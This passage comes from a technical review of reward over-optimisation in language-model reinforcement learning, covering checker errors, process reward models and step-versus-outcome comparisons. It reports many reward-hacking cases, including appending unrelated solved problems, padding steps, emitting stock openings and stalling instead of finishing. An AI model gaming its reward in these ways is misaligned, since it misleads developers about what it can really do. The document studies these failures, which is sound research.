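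Pass-or-fail marks can't have heavy tails, because no error is larger than 1. But the checker that accepted wrong expansions still trained the wrong behaviour, because its errors depended on how the model reached its answer. The theorems that guarantee good results assume independence, which Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimisation is useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and finds that light-tailed errors can then be harmful too.

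### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao and colleagues had already measured such a fall in 2022. Because human judgements are expensive, they let a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy, either by picking the best of $n$ answers or by training with PPO, and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and later fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score:

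$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss, and both can depend on the proxy. By these formulas, the gain from best-of-$n$ falls to zero at four times the divergence where it peaks, and the gain from reinforcement learning does so at about seven times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

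Independent normal errors can't produce these curves, because with such errors the expected true reward never falls as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors had a different distribution or another mechanism produced the curves.

Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. For $M$ comparisons and a permitted divergence of $K$, they found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

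$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

Their theoretical model resembles the thousand-output example, since it treats training as choosing among draws from a normal distribution using limited comparisons. The formula fitted well in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. It implies that protection grows slowly with more data. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence, and doubling the gain achievable with a thousand comparisons would require a trillion.

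### Random errors in automatic checkers

Automatic checkers make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a wrong answer that passes, and a false negative is a right answer that fails. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when both occur at random. A right answer then earns more than a wrong one, on average, by

$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}$$

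Comparing answers within a group removes any reward that right and wrong answers share, leaving only $J$. The theory predicts that if $J$ is positive, the policy eventually becomes as accurate as it would with a perfect checker, but more slowly. If $J$ is zero, the policy should learn nothing, and if $J$ is negative, it should get worse. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems showed the predicted switch from improvement to decline at $J = 0$.

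Random errors still increase the number of episodes needed for learning. In the step-four example, reversing a random 20% of marks reduces the average update from 0.15 to 0.09 and raises the variance of the updates from 0.04 to 0.054, so measuring the average update with the same relative accuracy takes nearly four times as many episodes.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found a similar tolerance when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems. They reversed the marks for whole groups of answers at random, with a fresh draw each time a problem came up. At error rates up to 20%, the average test score stayed within 1 point of the clean result of 89.0, and at 30% it was 2 points below that result. The experiment is too small to rule out a larger loss, since the confidence interval at 20% ran from a loss of 2.9 points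 to a gain of 1.8. Reversing the marks of individual answers did more damage. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 86.4, against 90.0 for clean training.

Not every model is so robust. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when training reversed the marks on 30% of questions, although $J$ was still 0.4. Plesner and colleagues also point out that their random errors don't represent persistent blind spots. $J$ can be misleading when a checker has such blind spots. It is 0.2 for both faulty checkers in the step-four example, yet one improves the policy and the other makes it worse.

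### Systematic errors in automatic checkers

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors directly. They trained two models to add and subtract long decimals, a task where they could always compute the true answer. With a correct checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Random errors in the checker mostly delayed learning.

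Systematic false negatives also caused delays, because the models learned to avoid whatever the checker rejected. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Both models improved at arithmetic only after one learned to reply in Chinese and the other learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers that were only close to correct, nearly every attempt soon earned full reward, which left nothing to learn from, and accuracy stalled below the level reached with clean training. Egashira and colleagues also tested a checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% for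 clean training.

The words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. Answers that began with "Certainly" usually did the sum properly, while rewarding "python" taught the model to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. Egashira and colleagues measured this with a trigger's conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the outputs that contain it. Common triggers led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a positive value could spread along with the good behaviour around them, whereas rare ones with a negative value disappeared.

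A checker's initial error rate is a poor guide to how much its errors will harm training. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer with one that accepted them on both sides. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start, but training with it ended worse, probably because the models learned to overestimate or underestimate.

Policies also learn to exploit triggers that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues with a language-model judge that tended to approve stock openings. By the end of training, 94% of the policy's outputs were just the phrase "Thought Process:". With another pass-or-fail judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly to empty answers.

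### How an exploited error grows

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a condition for when such errors spread. They divide outputs into correct ones ($G$), wrong ones that the checker accepts ($H$) and rejected ones ($N$). Each group has a gradient, the direction that most increases the log-probability of producing it. Let $a$ be the gradient for $G$ minus the gradient for $N$, let $b$ be the gradient for $H$ minus the gradient for $G$, and let $q$ be the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. With exact gradients and no false negatives, $q$ grows exactly when

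$$a\cdot b + q\,\|b\|^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct outputs. The second is never negative and grows with $q$, so accepted errors can increase the training pressure towards more of them. For the checker that accepts wrong expansions, the two terms start at 0.16 and 0.28, so the error becomes more common. It would not if the first term were negative enough to outweigh the second.

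Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record can't show whether the checker accepts wrong answers. The prompts, outputs, marks and gradients would be the same if every accepted answer were correct. Collecting more episodes with the same checker therefore doesn't expose the errors, and finding them requires outside evidence of correctness.

Zhang's experiment shows that fixed errors don't always grow. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, using either the original tests (about three per problem) or a stricter set (about a hundred). The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But after 400 steps, with five runs per method, the model trained on the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher on held-out problems, and Zhang's analysis put the likely upper limit of that difference at 0.75.

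Zhang audited 2,821 programs that had been counted as wrongly accepted. Nearly half contained genuine bugs, and most of the rest had failed the stricter tests because those tests were flawed. But the share of accepted errors was about the same at the end of training as at the start, and the model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program before training. In the largest category, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model probably had no single trick to learn, such as writing the word "python" or giving an empty answer, that would work across many tasks. The experiment used small models and a short run, so a stronger model might still find a pattern in what the tests miss.

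### When a wrong reward helps

Whether an error matters also depends on what the policy already does. Shang and colleagues study this in a simplified setting with one prompt, exact gradients and a softmax policy, which gives each output an adjustable score and turns the scores into probabilities. If the outputs don't share features, training changes an output's score at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

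where $\pi(y)$ is the output's probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $\bar r$ the policy's average reward. Outputs with above-average rewards gain, but common ones gain much faster than rare ones.

This makes some errors benign. If a bad output gets the wrong reward but still scores below average, training still makes it rarer. An error on a very rare output also has little effect, because the output's low probability shrinks its contribution. The guarantee for rare outputs weakens quickly in long runs, because the probability threshold below which it holds falls exponentially with training time. This is consistent with Egashira and colleagues' experiments, in which rare triggers spread.

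The most obvious harmful error is a high reward for a bad output, which can lead to reward hacking. A moderate reward for a bad but common output can also do harm, because the policy may converge to that output before it finds a better one.

The same mechanism makes some errors beneficial. Suppose the best output earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and everything else earns −1. The policy starts with a 10% chance of producing the mediocre output and a 0.1% chance of producing the best one. Its average reward is about −0.82, so the two outputs have similar advantages, 1.62 and 1.82. But the mediocre output is a hundred times as common, so its score rises 89 times as fast. Once the policy produces it almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8 and updates towards the best output are very small. If a proxy wrongly gave the mediocre output −1, the policy would learn to produce the best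 output without getting stuck on the mediocre one first.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output starts out rare enough. If the best output has initial probability $p$, training takes at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$ units of time with the correct reward and at most on the order of $p^{-1}$ with the wrong one. The guaranteed ratio between these times therefore grows only as $p^{-1/13}$, which is about 3 when $p$ is one in a million, though the actual ratio may be larger. A mediocre output needn't delay learning if it resembles the best one.

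Partial credit is a practical case. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO to follow two formatting instructions at once. They compared a reward that gave half a point for each instruction with one that gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could teach it only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked. The exceptions included cases where partial credit taught both instructions quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed. The all-or-nothing reward also requires that the model sometimes follow both instructions at the start of training.

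This dependence on the policy makes reward models hard to judge in isolation. The usual test is ranking accuracy, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. Shang and colleagues modified this test to ignore mistakes among answers that score below the policy's average. Across 13 reward models and four language models, the new measure usually predicted training results better, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4.

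### A racing boat and a search agent

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known example of an exploited proxy. An agent played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The designers wanted the agent to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. According to an account from the Manhattan Institute, the agent found a sheltered lagoon with three targets and circled there, hitting them repeatedly. It crashed into other boats and caught fire, yet scored more than it could have by completing the course.

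DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that was not potential-based, the same flaw that led the bicycle agent to ride in loops. A boat that follows the course hits targets, so the score would have been a reasonable measure of progress for an ordinary player. It became a bad measure only when the agent found the lagoon, where points were unrelated to progress.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar problem in a language-model agent trained to answer questions with a search tool. The reward was the sum of five parts. One measured how far the answer's words overlapped with the reference answer, another rewarded answers that drew on the retrieved text, and the other three penalised too many searches, repeated queries and badly formed tool calls. A wrong answer could still earn points for drawing on the retrieved text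 and avoid the penalties.

At step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the reference on 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000 this had fallen to 19.9%, while the training score had risen to about 0.50 and the measure of how well answers drew on retrieved text had reached about 88%. The agent made only about one search per question, which kept the penalties low but may have been too few for questions that needed two facts. Around step 1,302, the run collapsed into overlong, cut-off outputs. Verma doubled the length limit, but the collapse returned at step 1,416.

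Verma blames adding the reward's components together, because a model could earn some combination of behaviour points without answering correctly, whatever the weights. This explanation fits the fall in accuracy well. The second collapse is weaker evidence, because it rules out the length limit as the root cause but doesn't show what the cause was. The training score and the exact-match figure also came from different questions, so overfitting may explain part of the gap.

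## What do step-by-step reward models add, and how do they fail?

### Three sources of step labels

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, so it can show which step went wrong. Developers build one by collecting solutions, labelling their steps and training a model to predict the labels. The labels can come from people, from further attempts by a model, or from a prompted judge, which measure different things.

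People can label whether a step is correct. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), annotators looked for the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that states something false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every earlier step counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used three labels: positive for a step that is correct, reasonable and makes progress, neutral for a step that is correct and reasonable but makes no progress, and negative for any other step. Human labels are expensive, and annotators miss mistakes that look right to a careful reader.

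Rollout labels need no annotators. As in VinePPO, a step's chance of success is estimated by the share of a model's continuations from that step that reach the right answer. A PRM trained on these shares is close to a critic, because it learns the value function of the model that wrote the continuations. The shares are unbiased estimates of expected success but biased estimates of whether the step is correct. Suppose one step contains an error that the model corrects 30% of the time, while another step is correct but leads to a calculation that the model gets right only 5% of the time. A common rule calls a step good if at least one continuation succeeds. With eight continuations, the wrong step passes 94% of the time and the correct one fails 66% of the time. More continuations would make the correct step more likely to pass, but also the wrong one.

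Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that PRMs trained on rollout labels were worse at locating mistakes than PRMs trained on labels from people or from a language-model judge. They recommend keeping only the solutions on which the rollouts and a judge agree. Scores on ProcessBench also favor human labels over rollout labels. This benchmark has 3,400 solutions, and for each one a PRM has to find the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 31.5 for Math-Shepherd, which was trained on rollout labels, and 56.5 for a PRM trained on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues. The two PRMs have different base models, so the labels may explain only part of the gap.

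A prompted judge is a language model that reads a solution and marks each step. Its marks measure how plausible each step seems to that model. Rahman and colleagues had a judge check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. A process reward model trained on the votes scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, against 63.9 with a single check. When the judge was given the correct final answer, the score was only 66.4, because the judge then tended to approve flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and reject sound steps in solutions that didn't. Voting removes only the mistakes that vary from one check to the next, so it reduces the variance of the labels but not the judge's bias.

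*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) distinguishes two such biases. An under-critical judge accepts wrong steps, and an over-critical judge rejects correct ones. During training, a model tends to exploit the first bias and avoid whatever triggers the second, as happened with the faulty arithmetic checkers.

Language models are less accurate judges when their judgments can't be checked by calculation. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked three language models whether written critiques of chatbot answers were sound. The models were right 73%, 49% and 27% of the time. When they compared each critique with the main points of a human critique, their accuracy rose to 92%, 86% and 73%. The test had only 49 samples, but improvements this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

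### Right answers for wrong reasons

Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison of outcome and step supervision on a language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model answered wrong. Reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems where human annotators found at least one wrong step in the solution.

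| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome-trained scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then training against the outcome-trained scorer | Outcome-trained scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% |
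| Imitation, then training against the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows have almost the same final-answer error, but the model that was rewarded only for answers used faulty reasoning to reach them more often. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still arrived at the right total. The annotators often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both annotators had to object and 31.7% if only one did, so the small differences among the last four rows mean little.

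The outcome-trained scorer did almost as well as the PRM, although its labels came only from final answers. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the scorer than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. The two scorers were also not independent, because the researchers had only 1,560 annotated solutions and so started the PRM as a copy of the outcome-trained scorer.

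### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

Lightman and colleagues collected far more labels, about 800,000 across 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from the MATH set. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote the solutions. To learn more from each label, they mostly showed annotators solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the PRM must have misjudged at least one step. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

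Lightman and colleagues had a model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, then had a scorer pick one. The PRM's choice was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome-trained scorer and 69.6% for a majority vote. The PRM and the outcome-trained scorer had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison in which the large PRM labelled the same data to train smaller scorers. Scorers trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. Part of their advantage over scorers trained on final-answer checks came from solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning, which the answer check counts as good.

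This experiment used the PRM only to choose among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues didn't train the model that wrote them against it, and choosing puts much less pressure on a scorer than training does. Picking the best of $n$ outputs moves the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 6.5 for 1,860 solutions. Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling unless the designers impose one. Suppose the model writes some trick that fools the PRM once in a million solutions. A set of 1,860 contains the trick 0.2% of the time, and the next problem starts again from the same odds. A training run that samples 4,000 solutions per update would find it about once in 250 updates, and each discovery would make the trick more likely afterwards.

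The PRM also made errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the problem asks for the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. After Alice's move, two of the six balls in Bob's bag are the colour she chose, so the answer is one third. The model overlooked the second ball and answered one sixth, and the PRM accepted the argument. Selecting among solutions was enough to expose weaknesses in the outcome-trained scorer. On the easiest problems, its choices became slightly worse as the number of solutions grew, while the PRM's didn't.

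### Rewarding progress

Rollout labels don't have to come from the model in training. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step's reward should be the change it makes to the chance of a right answer, and that a separate policy, the prover, should supply that chance. Their update multiplies each step's log-probability gradient by

$$Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) + w\,A^\mu(s_t,a_t)$$

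where $Q^\pi$ is the expected outcome if the model in training finishes the solution, $A^\mu$ is the advantage of the step under the prover $\mu$, and $w$ is the proxy weight. If the model were its own prover, the extra term would only make the average update $1+w$ times as large, without changing its direction.

A prover that solves every problem from any position can't tell a good step from a useless one, and neither can a prover that always fails. One way to tune its strength is to let the prover make $K$ attempts from each position and succeed if any of them is right. A step from which the model succeeds with probability $q$ then has a value of

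$$1-(1-q)^K$$

If two candidate steps have success rates of 5% and 15%, their chances of succeeding at least once differ by 10 percentage points with one attempt, 29 with 4 attempts, 19 with 32 and less than 1 with 100. In search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, four attempts worked best. A prover can be weaker than the model it helps. When Setlur and colleagues trained models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, the smaller model was the better prover for both, and accuracy ended more than 7 percentage points higher than with outcome-only training.

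The formula credits each step only with its own progress, which biases the update towards positions from which the prover can finish. The safety property of advantages requires crediting each step with all later progress too, so it can't explain the gain. Suppose one step gives the model an 80% chance of success and lowers the prover's chance by 10 points, while another gives the model a 70% chance and raises the prover's by 10 points. With $w=1$, the update favours the second step. But the formula also rewards the model for promising steps inside failed solutions and leads it to try more routes. After training, the model solved some problems that the original model had missed in 256 attempts.

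Training failed when the reward was the prover's chance of success (the Q-value) instead of the change in that chance (the advantage). The model learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A prover can solve a problem just as well after it is restated, so this step has a high Q-value but an advantage of about zero. Training converged on this reward instead of the larger one for solving the problem. Setlur and colleagues print four of the model's answers, and only one is right.

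### Why DeepSeek left step scores out

DeepSeek-AI tried PRMs while developing DeepSeek-R1 and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. It found that a "step" in general reasoning is hard to define, and that it is hard to check reliably whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels weren't good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale. The company also concluded that a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining the PRM in response takes more computation and complicates training. It still considered PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search.

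That conclusion fits the results of Lightman and colleagues, whose PRM worked well as a selector. But the conclusion comes from experience rather than a controlled experiment, and it doesn't separate errors in the step scores from errors in how the training reward combined them.

### Three exploits

Rahman and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with process reward models that read a whole solution, mark each step and then give an overall verdict of right or wrong. They tried three reward formulas, and the trained model exploited each one in a different way.

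The simplest formula ignored the step marks and gave a reward of 1 for a favourable verdict. The model learned to attempt the problem, fail, and then add an unrelated problem that it could solve. Asked how many minutes a walk takes, it answered 2.5 instead of 204, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2 and received a reward of 1. With both versions of the PRM, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 updates while test accuracy fell almost to zero. A scorer that gave only a verdict, with no step marks, also failed, but not until about update 400. The verdict is a single judgement on the whole text, so a correct ending could outweigh the failed attempt. Taking the lowest step mark would have penalised that attempt, provided that the PRM had recognised its mistakes. The researchers chose a simpler remedy and gave no reward unless the solution contained exactly one answer and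 nothing after it.

**Inflating the number of steps.** Another formula included the share of steps marked correct. For a solution with $n$ steps, $k$ of them marked correct, and a verdict $y$ of 1 or 0, the reward was

$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

A model can raise its average step score by adding easy steps. If 4 of a solution's 19 steps are wrong, 79% are correct. Adding 20 trivially true steps raises that share to 90% without fixing any of the errors. The model learned to pad its solutions in this way. It solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps at update 80 and in 39 steps at update 270, with new steps such as "we need to understand the problem and the notation used." The longer solution lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16 before discarding it, but one wrong step in 39 lowers the share of correct steps only about half as much as one in 19.

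Padding also appeared with a formula that looks safer. It trained the model only on steps marked correct in accepted solutions and steps marked wrong in rejected ones. Without a penalty on the number of steps, the solutions kept growing. The PRM found few mistakes in the very long ones, so almost every step kept its credit.

**Collapsing to one step.** A third formula, from earlier work, gave each of the $K$ steps in a solution a reward of $+1/K$ or $-1/K$ and credited each step with its own reward plus all later ones. Before normalisation, the first of ten correct steps gets 1 and the last gets 0.1, for an average of 0.55, while a correct solution written as one step gets 1 throughout. The model therefore put its whole solution inside a single pair of step tags. This also hid mistakes. The PRM split the text into parts and typically marked the first part correct, and that mark became the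 reward for the whole solution.

In the second and third cases, the model changed how it divided its text into steps, which the formulas had treated as fixed. With more accurate step marks, the model would have gained less reward from padding, since it would have had fewer doubtful steps to dilute. But it would still have had an incentive to write everything as one step, because that incentive exists even when every mark is right.

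### Sums, averages and minimums

Reinforcement learning normally sums rewards, so using step scores as rewards favors longer solutions. The table compares four ways to combine the scores from a PRM that gives each sound step 0.9 and each flawed step 0.1.

| Solution | Sum | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sound steps | 9.0 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| 30 sound steps | 27.0 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.9 |
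| 10 steps, one flawed | 8.2 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| 30 steps, one flawed | 26.2 | 0.87 | 0.005 | 0.1 |

Summing the step scores gives a flawed 30-step solution almost three times the score of a flawless 10-step one. Averaging them removes most of the reward for length, but padding can still hide an error. Multiplying them, as Lightman and colleagues did to get the probability that every step is correct, penalizes length so heavily that 30 sound steps score about the same as 10 steps with a flaw. Only the minimum separates sound solutions from flawed ones by a wide margin at both lengths, and extra steps can never raise it.

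When Lightman and colleagues chose among finished solutions, the rule for combining step scores hardly mattered. Choosing by the product of the scores solved 78.2% of the problems and choosing by the minimum solved 77.6%, a difference of three problems. The rule matters much more in training, where the model can change the length of its solutions to raise its score. *Stop Summation* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways to value a step, the usual sum of the scores from that step onwards and the lowest of those scores. With the sum, training collapsed almost at once. With the minimum, it performed about as well as training on checked final answers and needed only 30% as many updates. The minimum didn't stop reward hacking completely, and the paper's best model also used checked answers for a tenth of the training problems.

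Scoring a solution by its lowest step score discards most of the information a PRM is supposed to add. A solution with five equally bad errors gets the same score as a solution with one, so fixing four of the five doesn't raise the score. Under Cheng and colleagues' rule, sound steps before the worst one also receive its low value, which brings back part of the credit assignment problem that step scores were meant to solve.

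It also makes the reward depend on a single score, and the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low. This is the reverse of the critic's overestimation problem. If each score has an independent error between −0.1 and +0.1, the minimum for ten equally good steps averages 0.08 too low, and for thirty steps 0.09 too low. A one-step solution has no such penalty. The minimum therefore removes the incentive to pad but leaves a small incentive to write fewer steps. Wrongly rejecting a step also does more harm than it would in a sum, because one false rejection is enough to give a good solution a low reward.

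### Newer scorers under training pressure

Many recent PRMs explain their marks in words. *STRIDE* (2026), for example, trains a verifier to turn the final outcome into a written analysis of every step. Written reasoning also seems to help in training. After Rahman and colleagues blocked appended problems, the PRM that explained each mark before giving its verdict brought the model to an average of 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for the PRM that gave marks without reasons and 43.9% for checking against the true answers. The 47.4% run used only the verdict as the reward, so the step marks helped the PRM reach a better verdict without giving the model a step total to inflate.

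This order reversed on ProcessBench, where the PRM that gave no reasons scored 67.5 and the one that gave reasons scored 65.7. ProcessBench contains ordinary solutions that weren't optimised against either PRM, so it can't measure how well a PRM stays accurate under such optimisation.

Wang and colleagues tried to keep the scorer up to date. Their models write critiques of chatbot answers, and a second model learns from human critiques to predict how good each new critique is. As training changes the critiques, they keep retraining this scorer on fresh examples paired with human critiques. This method performed about as well as having human critiques for all the data. They rejected recall, the share of the human's points that a critique mentions, as the measure of critique quality because it tended to cause reward hacking. Recall doesn't penalize extra points, so a critique can raise its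 score by listing every possible objection, much as a solution could raise its average by adding easy steps. They used a score that also penalizes irrelevant points.

These successes come from fairly mild conditions. Rahman and colleagues limited answers to 2,048 tokens, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI trained purely by reinforcement learning, could write at least 32,768. Even within the 2,048-token limit, Rahman and colleagues' PRM missed errors in solutions that the model had padded, so its resistance to hacking may not carry over to models that reason at much greater length.

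## When do intermediate rewards beat outcome rewards in direct comparisons?

The fairest way to judge an intermediate signal is to train the same model with and without it, then test both versions on the task itself. Results so far are mixed. Even in the most detailed comparison, the same step scores helped on one type of task and hurt on three others. They helped overall only when the researchers phased them out partway through training.

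### Editing film trailers

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. They built four types of task from 49 films and their released trailers. In Content Selection, the agent picks the shots that belong in a stretch of the trailer. In Narrative Sequencing, it puts shots in order, and in Rough Cut, it decides where each shot starts and ends. Fine Cut is much longer because the agent has to choose dialogue, place the music, handle the transitions and render the video. The untrained model averaged 87 turns on Fine Cut and 15 to 22 on the other tasks, with a limit of 100.

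Each run lasted 50 updates, with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks per update. The outcome reward was a score from 0 to 1 for the finished edit. For the intermediate signal, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored every turn −1, 0 or +1, and the researchers averaged three such judgements. Turn $t$ of attempt $i$ then had the advantage

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + w\,A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$$

Here $A_i^{\text{out}}$ is the usual GRPO advantage for the whole attempt. $A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$ compares the turn's score with the scores at the same turn number in other attempts at the same task. One run kept the proxy weight $w$ at 0.5 throughout, and another lowered it from 0.5 to zero between updates 20 and 30. The table gives average scores over four attempts at each of 81 test tasks, which came from six films that the model hadn't trained on.

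| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Step scores, fixed weight | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Step scores, decayed weight | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |

Outcome rewards alone improved every type of task. Adding step scores at a fixed weight undid much of that improvement on the three shorter types. On Content Selection, the result was worse than no training and about the same as an agent would get by selecting every clip (0.478). On Fine Cut, however, the fixed weight beat outcome rewards alone, and the decayed weight did better than both. Fine Cut accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the decayed run's overall lead over outcome-only training.

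Each method had only one training run. The decayed run started from the fixed-weight run's checkpoint at update 20, so the large gap between them comes entirely from later updates. The decayed run's lead over outcome-only training is less certain, because it is only 0.034 overall and comes mainly from 26 Fine Cut tasks.

The grading is another reason for caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro determined the whole Fine Cut score, so part of the gain there may reflect preferences that the two Gemini models share. A fixed formula graded the other two tasks. Compared with outcome rewards alone, the decayed weight scored 0.017 lower on Content Selection and 0.052 higher on Narrative Sequencing.

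### Why the agent stopped finishing

Under the fixed weight, 44.1% of attempts hit a limit before the agent finished, compared with 0.3% under outcome rewards alone and 6.2% under the decayed weight. The agent made 166 tool calls per attempt instead of 52. On the three shorter types of task, its attempts grew from 32–38 turns to 70–85. The step scores kept rising during training, while the outcome reward fell after update 30.

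The judge's instructions may explain this. A turn earned +1 if it found new and relevant information, made a verified correction or clearly advanced the edit. Routine file operations earned 0, and producing a valid answer file did not earn credit by itself. Suppose that at turn 30, seven of eight attempts inspect new footage and score 1, while the eighth writes its answer file and scores 0. The eighth attempt's process advantage is about −2.5. With a weight of 0.5, this lowers the advantage of the turn that finishes the task by about 1.2 and raises the advantage of the same turn in the other seven attempts by about 0.2 each.

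A judge could therefore score every turn correctly by its rules and still train the agent to put off finishing. The instructions penalised repetition only when the agent ran an identical command three times in a row and got matching results, so an agent that kept finding new footage to inspect could avoid the penalty.

### Good and bad turns in the same attempt

Zhao and colleagues suggest that Fine Cut gained more from step scores because its attempts mix good and bad turns, which outcome training can't tell apart. The researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash label the turns of the untrained model as positive, neutral or negative, and measured mixing in each attempt as

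$$\frac{2\min(n_+,\,n_-)}{n_+ + n_-}$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative turns. The measure is 0 if all the non-neutral turns have the same label and 1 if they divide equally. Half of it is the smallest share of those turns that a single verdict on the whole attempt must get wrong. Fine Cut averaged 0.651, so a single verdict would misjudge at least a third of its non-neutral turns. The other three types averaged between 0.297 and 0.390, which corresponds to 15% to 20%.

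The explanation is plausible, but four task types are too few to establish it. Rough Cut had more mixing than Narrative Sequencing (0.390 against 0.355), yet only Narrative Sequencing gained from the decayed weight. Fine Cut also had the longest attempts and the lowest starting score. The labels came from the same model that supplied the training signal, so that model's mistakes also affect the measure.

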